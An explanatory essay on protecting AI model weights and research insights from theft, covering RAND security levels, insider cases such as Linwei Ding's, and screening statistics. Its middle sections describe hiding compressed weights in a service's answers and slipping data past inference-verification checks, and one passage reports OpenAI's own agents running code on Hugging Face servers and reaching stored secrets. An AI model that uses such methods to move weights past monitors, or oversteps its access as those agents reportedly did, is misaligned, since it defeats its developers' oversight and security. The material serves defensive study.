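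The size of a weights file does not protect its encryption key, which may be only 32 bytes long. According to RAND, many experts think side channels, such as a computer's power use or the sounds it makes, are too slow to leak a full set of weights, but these channels can leak a key. A thief with the key would still need the encrypted file, but might find it on a poorly guarded backup disk.

Companies can also avoid distributing weights widely. Every Enigma station needed a machine and the current key, but people who use an AI model need only its answers. Even most of the developer's own researchers can work through software that runs the model without letting them copy the weights.

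A model's answers, however, reveal something about its weights, since each answer depends on them. Researchers have used ordinary customer access to work out one layer of several OpenAI models. This form of theft is the most like codebreaking, because the attacker studies the system's output without having to break in. Some of RAND's experts thought recovering a whole model this way would be very easy, while others thought it obviously infeasible.

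### RAND's routes and security levels

The scale that researchers now use to discuss weight security comes from RAND's study. Its team interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials, while compiling its list of 38 routes to the weights, which fall into nine categories. The team included a route if it found evidence of a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several of them knew of attacks that remain secret. RAND did not rate the role of people and procedure, so the last column is only a rough guide.

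| Category | Routes | Example | Role of people and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the company has not patched | Some |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | Large |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking the encryption | Small |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a forgotten copy of the weights | Large |
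| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Working out weights from a model's answers | Small |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Recording the signals that a chip gives off | Some |
| Physical access | 7 | Leaving an infected USB stick in the car park | Some |
| Supply chain | 3 | Attacking a supplier that has access | Some |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | Large |

The three categories in which people and procedure matter most contain 12 of the 38 routes. That doesn't mean they would account for a third of thefts, since RAND could have divided the routes differently. People also matter in other categories, because someone has to install the patches or plug in the USB stick. By contrast, RAND expected only a few capable states to succeed in attacking basic encryption methods. It made that judgement in 2024, before AI models began finding new attacks on ciphers.

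A mistake in procedure can cancel the protection that a model's large size provides. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data because an access token opened more files than the company intended. That is 19 times the size of a model with a trillion weights stored in the usual way.

RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. The experts rated how feasible each route was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight routes scored 1, the lowest rating, for the three weakest classes but higher for one or both of the strongest, so a company that worries only about criminals may never think of them. Each class has a matching security level, and RAND generally placed a defence in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks.

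| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Regular software updates, a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
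| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing, output limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when in service, eight independent layers |

The layers exist because an attacker may get through any one of them. Defending well against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A company with a perfectly secure network could still lose its weights to a bribed engineer. Network isolation is imperfect too. One expert told RAND that tests on classified networks, which have no intended connection to the internet, detected unintended communication about 300 times a year.

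RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but much less about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable.

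This disagreement matters because RAND defined each level by the attackers it should stop, but built its checklists from measures that experts recommend. A company could adopt all the measures listed for SL4 without knowing whether they would stop an SL4 attacker.

### How long a theft takes

A model with a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, would take up 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit (a billion bits) per second would take about 4.4 hours, so a thief could do it overnight while the staff were away.

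An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, stealing 2 terabytes of weights would take at least 200 days, which gives the company more than six months to notice.

RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Which view is right may depend on what the machines are for. A popular service has to send out a great deal of data, but an isolated store of weights has little reason to.

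Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30,000 bytes. A site limited to 10 gigabytes a day could serve about 330,000 such users, so a service with 100 million users would need 300 sites. Together, the sites could send out 3 terabytes a day. A thief who controlled all of them could take a different piece of the 2-terabyte model from each and have the whole model in 16 hours. To get the full benefit of the limit, the company therefore also has to keep an attacker in one site from reaching the others.

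### Shrinking the file

Companies often round a model's weights to shrink the file to half or a quarter of its size, since the model still works well. Brown and colleagues looked for ways to shrink it further. A company needs a compressed model that answers customers quickly, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later.

One method of compressing stolen weights divides them into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a list of standard groups. The thief sends the list once, and then sends only each match's position in the list. To reduce the damage to the model, the method can compress the differences between the original groups and their matches in the same way, and the thief trains the model further after the theft.

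The best results came from Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Before compression, it scored 56.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score about 25%. Brown and colleagues cut its weights from 16 bits each to an average of 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the number used in its original training. It then scored 54.9%. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14.

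A model with 7 billion weights fared much worse. At about 1.5 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%. At 3 bits it scored 65.5%, about what an existing compression method achieved. Brown and colleagues retrained this model on only 50 million tokens, so a thief with more computing power might do better.

They also suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold. This estimate rests only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals; they did not test whether the compressed model could still answer questions. Their claim that thieves could compress models 16-fold to 100-fold with little loss is therefore well supported only near the bottom of that range, and only for a small model.

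Even modest compression would weaken an egress limit. In the example above, compressing the weights to 3 bits each would shorten the theft from 200 days to 38, and compressing them to 1.15 bits would shorten it to 14 days.

### Hiding the weights in answers

Brown and colleagues also modelled a thief who has taken over the servers of a public AI service. The company inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief cannot simply send out the weights. Instead, the thief opens fake customer accounts and hides the weights in the service's answers to those accounts. Hiding data inside something innocent is called steganography.

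The model in this scenario has 1.8 trillion weights, or 28.8 trillion bits. The thief has 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data in each answer. If each account receives 240,000 bits of text a day, the thief gets:

240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day

At that rate the theft takes 6,000 days. Images, sound and video contain far more data than text and therefore leave more room to hide the weights. The same calculation gives these times, with and without the 32-fold compression that Brown and colleagues assume:

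| What each account receives every day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The second row matches the paper's main claim, that compression could cut the time for a theft "from months to days". But adding one image a day to the text makes the theft 51 times faster, a larger effect than that of compression. A company might therefore gain more by keeping the weights on servers that send out only text, and producing images and video elsewhere.

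Compression also improves the thief's chance of finishing undetected. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of discovery each day. With text alone, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is then about 0.2% (0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰) without compression and 83% with it.

Those percentages depend heavily on guesses, including the daily chance of discovery, which is assumed to stay the same however much data the thief sends. Compressing the weights would also take computing power on the company's own servers, which might attract attention. 32-fold compression leaves only half a bit per weight, and the small model's score had already dropped to 48.4% with slightly more than that.

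Brown and colleagues tested a few defences and preferred a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when the company installed that copy of the model. The watermark survived some further training, but they did not test whether it would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it. It could help a company trace a stolen model, but it would not stop anyone from running it.

### Checking the answers for hidden data

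A company can look for steganography by regenerating some of the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this on a second, trusted server.

A language model generates text one token at a time. It calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, then uses random numbers to choose among them. Those numbers come from a generator that starts from a known value, called the seed. A second server with the same model, question and seed should therefore choose the same tokens.

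Suppose an answer begins "The ship sailed at" and the seed leads to "dawn" as the next word. A thief who controls the first server could send "dawn" to mean 0 or "noon" to mean 1. Either word would look natural to a reader, but the second server would detect that "noon" doesn't match the seed.

The servers' outputs do not always match, even without a thief, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on, for example, how many requests they are handling at once. In the experiments, this left more than one plausible choice for about 2% of tokens. A careful thief could still hide data in those choices, so the check slows the leak but cannot stop it.

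Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. For the largest, they calculated that a thief avoiding detection could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing data. If a server sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. They based this estimate on the choices the check would allow, so it is cautious if their assumptions hold.

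However, the comparison assumes a thief who can fill all of the traffic with weights. The benefit would be smaller against one who could use only a tenth of each answer anyway, as Brown and colleagues assume. The calculation also assumes that the weights can't be compressed. If a thief could shrink the model 14-fold, the 200 days would fall to about two weeks.

The false alarm rate is unclear because the paper gives it as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. A million honest tokens would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second. Security staff might investigate 100 alarms but would probably start to ignore 10,000.

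The method also depends on several assumptions:

- The thief has no other way to get the weights out, such as a side channel or a stolen disk.
- Nobody has tampered with the second server or its software.
- The company keeps a complete and trustworthy log of questions, answers and seeds.
- The thief cannot predict or influence which answers the company will check.

Some of these are matters of procedure. The second server needs its own copy of the weights, so the company has one more machine to guard. If the same administrators run both servers, an intruder with one stolen password might control both. Somebody also has to act on the alarms, unless the company holds back each answer until it passes the check. Rinberg and colleagues present their method as one part of a move from SL3 to SL4, and say it cannot protect weights by itself.

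### Known leaks and thefts

Model weights have already leaked at least twice. In March 2023 the press reported that LLaMA, a language model made by Meta, had appeared online. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed the leak of a model that reportedly came close to GPT-4 in performance. RAND's count of leaked models is based on these two cases.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stated that there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of weight theft as of December 2025. The report distinguishes theft from leakage, so the LLaMA and Mistral leaks do not contradict it.

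The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. The Germans also had no confirmed case of anyone reading Enigma. A thief who wants to use a stolen model has good reason to keep quiet, and the company may not know about the theft. RAND notes that most state-backed hacking groups operate for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

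Break-ins reported in 2026 reached sensitive material other than weights. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own AI agents ran code on 41 servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also got into OpenAI's systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets. *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), from the same publication, reports that security researchers from the firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code with Claude's help during a security test in September. Passwords and keys can lead an attacker to the weights themselves.

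On 6 December, the Israeli news site ynet reported that security assessments had found OpenAI and Anthropic insufficiently protected against sophisticated state-backed attacks. The article, *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) ("Concern in the US"), warns that Chinese hackers could steal the companies' models, but does not report that they have. It adds that better security could be very costly for the companies.

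## What can insiders take, and can they be caught?

Encryption can't protect a secret from people who need the key to do their jobs, and some of those people have sold the key. AI companies face the same problem with staff who can access model weights. They also employ researchers whose most valuable knowledge is in their heads, where access controls can't protect it.

### What Schmidt and Walker sold

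An expired secret may still be very useful to a thief. Hans-Thilo Schmidt of the German cipher office sold daily Enigma keys to French intelligence. Although these keys couldn't decrypt messages sent on later days, they helped Rejewski work out the wiring of the rotors. The Germans could change the keys every night, but changing the wiring would have meant replacing the rotors in every machine.

John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, sold the Soviet Union keys that it could use directly. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* records that he sold cryptographic material from at least 1967 until he retired in 1976. The other main member of the ring was his friend Jerry Whitworth, also a Navy communications specialist, and Walker's brother and son took part too. The FBI arrested all four in May 1985. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Soviet Union could decipher supposedly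 secure naval messages from 1967 to 1983.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher's security depends on keeping the key secret, so anyone who handles the keys can expose everything those keys protect. Broadcasting to a whole fleet increases this risk because every ship that has to read the message needs a key.

Laura Heath, a US Army major, wrote a thesis on how John Walker compromised the Fleet Broadcasting System, which carried the Navy's operational orders to ships at sea. In the abstract, reprinted in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009), she asks why the system was defenceless against "one rogue sailor, acting alone". She blames late and superficial vetting of staff, which relied more on hunches than on scientific criteria. She also faults procedures that gave far too many people access to the keys and divided responsibility for security among many organisations,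 which left gaps between them.

She also found that the Navy's audits could not detect illicit copying, even in theory. An inspector who counts key lists can tell whether any sheets are missing, but no number of counts will reveal that someone photographed a sheet and put it back. To catch someone copying keys, the Navy would have had to watch people while they handled them or make sure that nobody handled them alone, which is the idea behind two-party authorisation.

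The authorities eventually learned about Walker from his former wife, years after he had left the Navy.

### The CIA's stolen hacking tools

In 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing a collection of the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The unit that made the tools consisted of specialists in breaking into other people's computers, so the CIA lacked the excuse available to Walker's superiors, that guarding keys was a dull job for people with little technical training.

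That October, an internal CIA task force reported that the unit had prioritized building tools over securing them. Its staff shared administrator passwords, and it had not separated most of its sensitive tools from one another or put effective controls on removable drives. The agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year after it happened. The task force admitted that if a foreign state had taken the files and not published them, the CIA might still not have known. A jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had worked in the unit.

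The unit's staff understood the risks better than almost anyone, so more training would probably have done little good. Their managers rewarded them for producing tools.

### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company took place at Google. Linwei Ding joined in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied confidential documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files, and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's cloud service.

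Google monitored some transfers out of its network, but the indictment states that Ding's method helped him avoid immediate detection. The indictment doesn't explain why, but a PDF made from pasted notes is a new file, so a system that tracked the original documents might not have recognised it.

| Date | What Ding did | What Google knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files | Its logs recorded the uploads, but it did not notice them |
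| June 2022 | Received emails about a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese company, at about $14,800 a month | Nothing |
| By May 2023 | Founded his own company in Shanghai | Nothing |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files, this time from China | It detected the uploads and questioned him |
| 8 December | Signed a statement that he had deleted everything | It did not know about the earlier files |
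| 14 December | Booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | Nothing |
| 26 December | Resigned | It received his resignation |
| 29 December | | It learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive, then cut off his access and searched his history |

The last search uncovered the 1,000 files, 19 months after the first upload. Google could have run the same search three weeks earlier, when it caught Ding uploading files from China. Instead it had him sign a statement. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, prosecutors presented evidence at trial that he copied the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he signed the statement.

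Google had guards, cameras, two-factor logins, and rules that restricted sensitive documents to staff who needed them, including Ding. It also compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in, and an impossible combination would alert the security team. While Ding was in China in December, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days, at Ding's request, to make it look as though he was at work. The indictment doesn't mention an alert. Investigators discovered the deception from entrance camera recordings.

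In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence but upheld the others. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding must also pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, about thirteen months of the salary the first Chinese company had offered him. He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected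 to him, and Hess (2026) gives the theft as the reason in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

Ding took descriptions of Google's chips and of the software that coordinates thousands of them. None of the seven categories of secrets was model weights. His company told its members that it just needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. The case is good evidence that an employee can remove a large amount of documentation unnoticed. It is weaker evidence about weight theft, because weights are far larger and most engineers have no reason to open them.

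The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" when explaining why it did not prove collusion with China, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description is less comforting for Google's security staff, because a disorganised thief had gone undetected for a year and a half. Google did catch him, but the material is still gone, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

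### Later cases at AI companies

In October 2026, US agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. No court has tried the case. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) describes the device as a $14 circuit board, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television.

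Prosecutors allege that Alfozan also used an AI tool made for OpenAI's staff to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company.

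Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that access inside the company had long been too broad. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared store, and anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The store was large and confusing, which may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the shared store doesn't contain model weights.

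Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can see. Such controls would limit a search through documents but would do much less against a microphone, because the people in a conference room talk about whatever they themselves have access to.

Contractors are insiders too. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection system to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which later weakened HAWK. A blog commentary on Anthropic's published risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says they had access to Mythos for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of the breach. The key let them query the models but not access the weights.

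Senior people are harder to supervise. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), says that by the time a security officer raises concerns, an executive may be too emotionally invested in a relationship to listen. He recommends giving other people in the company a way to intervene.

These cases, like a list of broken ciphers, include only what someone noticed, so they can't show how many insiders have gone undetected or whether those insiders are more careful.

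### Knowledge that leaves without a file

A company might spend millions of dollars on fifty failed experiments before it finds a change that halves the cost of training a model. A rival could learn the result in one sentence. RAND calls such discoveries algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper.

Algorithmic secrets are very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or almost three, each year. A rival that learned eight months' worth of these improvements at once could match the original developer with half the computing power it would otherwise need.

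An egress limit offers almost no protection against the theft of documents or ideas. At about 3,000 bytes per page, the 2,000 pages Ding took would be 6 megabytes as plain text. Even a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, spread evenly, would let them through in under a minute. A limit also wouldn't stop a researcher who remembers the main idea, since they don't have to send anything.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which an attacker might obtain an insight, some as simple as a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts they consulted rated the routes that exploit people and weak procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. By contrast, only the strongest attackers could use some of the routes to weights. Many of the people who give insights away mean no harm but talk too freely at a conference or to a friend at another company.

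The main remedy that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that each person sees only the part they need. This leaves fewer places where someone could find a complete insight and fewer people who could explain it. They set out five levels of protection for insights, parallel to the five for weights. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. Protecting insights is not fully separate from protecting weights, though, since someone who steals the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

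Compartmentalisation lowers the chance that a secret reaches a spy. If each employee independently has a 0.1% chance of being a spy and 3,000 people know a secret, the chance that at least one of them is a spy is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95%. If only 50 people know it, the chance is about 5%. The true benefit is smaller, because an intelligence service that knew who the 50 were would concentrate on them. But the company could also watch 50 people much more closely than 3,000.

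### Who counts as a sophisticated insider?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grades the company's own precautions. ASL-3, the grade Anthropic applies to its strongest models, requires it to protect their weights against most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but not against "sophisticated insiders". RAND's similarly named SL3 is a different standard, which is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates.

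The dispute is about how many people the exclusion covers. The policy defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic runs its models largely on computers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some of those companies' data-centre managers and executives can reach the machines, although Anthropic has never authorised them to access the weights.

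In an online exchange with an Anthropic employee, a critic argued that both readings are a problem for the company. If the definition includes these people, the standard doesn't require Anthropic to protect the weights against a large group of outsiders who may work for its competitors, and a reader of the policy would be unlikely to realize this. If the definition leaves them out, Anthropic has promised that protection, but the critic doubted it could provide it. He thought a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could extract the weights while a model was running.

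The employee replied that he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom work at Anthropic. On his reading, ASL-3 covers a partner's staff who can only reach the machines, and he believed Anthropic was well protected against them. But he could not explain the policy's wording, and he said he didn't know all the details of how the company had checked its partners' controls. He added that a theft by someone outside the standard's scope would still count as a security incident.

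Another participant defended the cloud companies. Amazon's Nitro system gives no Amazon employee, however senior, a way to log in to a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. The critic answered that attackers with physical access have a long history of defeating such protections.

The critic's argument about the wording is stronger. A person can have access to a system that processes weights without having permission to read them, and the policy mentions only the system. It is less clear whether such a person could steal the weights. The review of Nitro is good evidence against the simplest threat, an administrator who logs in and copies a file, but weaker evidence against a team that can open the machine while the weights are decrypted for use. A cloud company's executives would also need help from engineers, and each extra accomplice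 makes discovery more likely.

In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company says its protections are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or nation-states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. It adds that no developer of the most advanced models currently meets that higher standard. Anthropic has an interest in saying that its competitors are no better, and it cannot inspect their defences. Its admission about its own protections is more believable because it goes against the company's interest.

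The company also expects the problem to grow. It keeps adding computers at providers whose security varies, and stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as the company blocks other ways of copying its models' abilities.

### Three spies among 3,000 staff

A company might prefer to find its spies before they take anything. Suppose it has a test that identifies 99% of spies and wrongly flags 1% of honest people. The test could be an interview, a lie detector or software that detects odd behaviour. The company has 3,000 employees, of whom 3 are spies.

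| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 2.97 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Honest employees | 29.97 | 2,967.03 | 2,997 |
| Total | about 33 | about 2,967 | 3,000 |

The test flags about 33 people, and 30 of them are honest, so someone who fails this "99% accurate" test has only a one-in-eleven chance of being a spy. Honest employees outnumber spies by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate flags more honest people than there are spies. The test would still flag 30 people if the company had no spies.

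No known test of loyalty is nearly that good. A test that caught 80% of spies and flagged 10% of honest staff would flag about 300 innocent people and, on average, two or three spies. Software that runs continuously also accumulates false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest employees each month, and each month's mistakes were independent, it would flag 11% of them, or about 340 people, at least once in a year.

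Combining tests can help. If everyone flagged by the first test took a second one, equally accurate and with unrelated errors, an average of 0.3 honest employees and 2.9 spies would fail both, so nearly all of those who failed both would be guilty. But the errors must be unrelated. If both tests react to foreign travel, an honest engineer who visits her parents abroad every year will probably fail both.

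A specific lead works better than mass screening for the same reason. Before December 2023, Ding was one of many thousands of Google employees moving files. By the end of the month, Google knew that while in China he had uploaded documents and presented himself as the head of a company, and one search of his records was then enough. Companies can make more use of such leads by searching an employee's whole history after any serious warning, instead of asking the employee what else there is.

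Screening may still deter people, or persuade an intelligence service to choose an easier target. The table doesn't include those benefits, which are hard to measure because nobody can count the spies who stayed away. A company that uses a screening test should at least treat a positive result as a reason to look further, and never as a finding of guilt.

### Recruiting former intelligence officers

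AI companies have begun to hire people who used to catch spies for the government. Ma gives the numbers of counterintelligence hires that Reuters compiled from data by Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks jobs:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

Most of the salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000. The count depends on how Revelio classifies jobs, and some of these people may guard against outside hackers rather than colleagues. The count also measures effort, and there is no comparable figure for results.

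Some of the new staff do watch insiders. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles. OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta put its most advanced AI team in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

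Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, it told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and would probably continue to. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure employees. A background check can catch a false identity, but it can't predict what an honest applicant will do years later if someone threatens a relative or offers a large sum of money.

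Unlike most engineers, former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit people. But their old agencies are not an obvious model, because the CIA lost its hacking tools to one of its programmers, and the NSA reformed its internal controls only after Edward Snowden, a contractor, had copied its files. AI agents increasingly work inside company systems with the same permissions as staff, which makes them a new kind of insider that background checks were not designed for.

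### What vetting and secrecy cost

Most of RAND's lower-level measures against insiders would barely disrupt work. The two lowest security levels for insights consist largely of good practice that many AI companies may already follow, and the third adds formal classification of documents and a programme to detect insider threats. The top two levels would change working conditions much more, requiring staff to work in isolated, shielded rooms, undergo vetting to government standards, and accept limits on remote work, travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict with productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights. A company can restrict access to a weights file without much affecting the researchers who never open it, but to protect insights it has to restrict the researchers themselves.

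Compartments also stop people from helping each other. A researcher who isn't allowed to see a neighbouring project cannot point out its mistakes or reuse its results, and two teams may run the same expensive experiment without knowing it. Secrecy about failures can even damage security, as Anderson found with cash machines.

Competition makes companies reluctant to slow down for security. AsiaOne reports that Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The same article says that in August an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. If that is right, the company had decided that keeping the old arrangement would do it more harm than slowing down.

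Employees born abroad would probably be wrongly flagged more often than their colleagues. Ding is a Chinese national and Alfozan a Saudi one, so managers may be tempted to treat nationality as a warning sign. Suppose that 1,000 of the 3,000 staff in the earlier example are foreign-born. If the test wrongly flags 2.5% of them, because it reacts to foreign relatives and foreign trips, and 0.25% of everyone else, it will still flag about 30 honest people, 25 of them foreign-born. Those 25 would face interviews, delays and lost assignments, and some would go to work for a competitor, perhaps in the country the company was worried about.

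Nationality is also a poor guide to who will betray secrets. Schmidt was a German who worked for a German cipher office, Philby was a British intelligence officer, and Walker was an American sailor who did it for money. An employer that concentrated on foreigners would have overlooked all three.

A foreign government can put more pressure on an employee whose family lives within its reach. That employee is often the first to know of the threat, and the company will hear about it only if reporting it is safe. An engineer who expects to lose access or a visa for mentioning a call from an embassy has a strong reason to say nothing.

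## How does routine weaken security at AI companies?

Schmidt, Walker and Ding took material deliberately, but most people who weaken an organisation's security don't intend to take anything. They skip a step because it is slow or awkward, nothing bad happens, and skipping it gradually becomes routine.

### How a shortcut becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, although its engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The original design allowed for no such damage, but when engineers found some after an early flight, they studied it and concluded that the seals could tolerate it. NASA kept flying. Every safe return seemed to confirm the engineers' conclusion, and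 when a later flight came back with worse damage, it was only slightly worse than what they had already accepted. Challenger launched on an unusually cold morning, a seal failed, and all seven people on board died. Vaughan thought that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, but that their idea of an acceptable risk had gradually shifted.

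People easily stop following security rules because the inconvenience is immediate and they seldom see the benefit. An Enigma operator who chose AAA as his message key saved some effort, and his message still arrived. The bank managers who gave a visiting engineer both halves of a key got back to their desks sooner, and the cash machine worked.

A long run without trouble is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Suppose a manager thinks a shortcut is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 5% chance of a damaging theft each year. Even if the shortcut carries that risk, there is a 70% chance of seven years without a theft (0.95⁷). After seven quiet years, the manager should be only 59% confident that the shortcut is harmless (1 ÷ 1.7), up from 50%. If the company would notice only half of all thefts, the manager should be only 54% confident.

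NASA could inspect the damaged shuttle seals because it recovered the boosters from the sea. But a thief who copies a key leaves the original in place, so people may keep treating a shortcut as harmless after it has led to a theft.

### The Microsoft key from 2016

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of senior American officials using a key that Microsoft created seven years earlier. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US government set up the Board, which included officials and outside experts, to investigate major cyber incidents.

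When someone logs in to Microsoft's email, the company's identity system issues a token, a small file that identifies the user, and signs it with a private key. The email server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who has the private key can forge a token for any user and read that user's mail without a password.

Microsoft used separate signing keys for consumers and organisations. It replaced the organisations' keys automatically and meant to do the same for the consumer keys, but staff still replaced those by hand, and not often. In 2021, after a major outage linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but work on the consumer system ran into difficulties, and the key still worked in June 2023, 27 months later. No automatic alert warned staff that a key in use was getting old.

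Microsoft deliberately stopped replacing keys after a replacement caused an outage that everyone noticed, and leaving the keys alone caused no visible harm for two years. This fits Vaughan's account of NASA well, except that NASA's standards slipped gradually from the start. Microsoft's drift came later, when the pause became normal practice.

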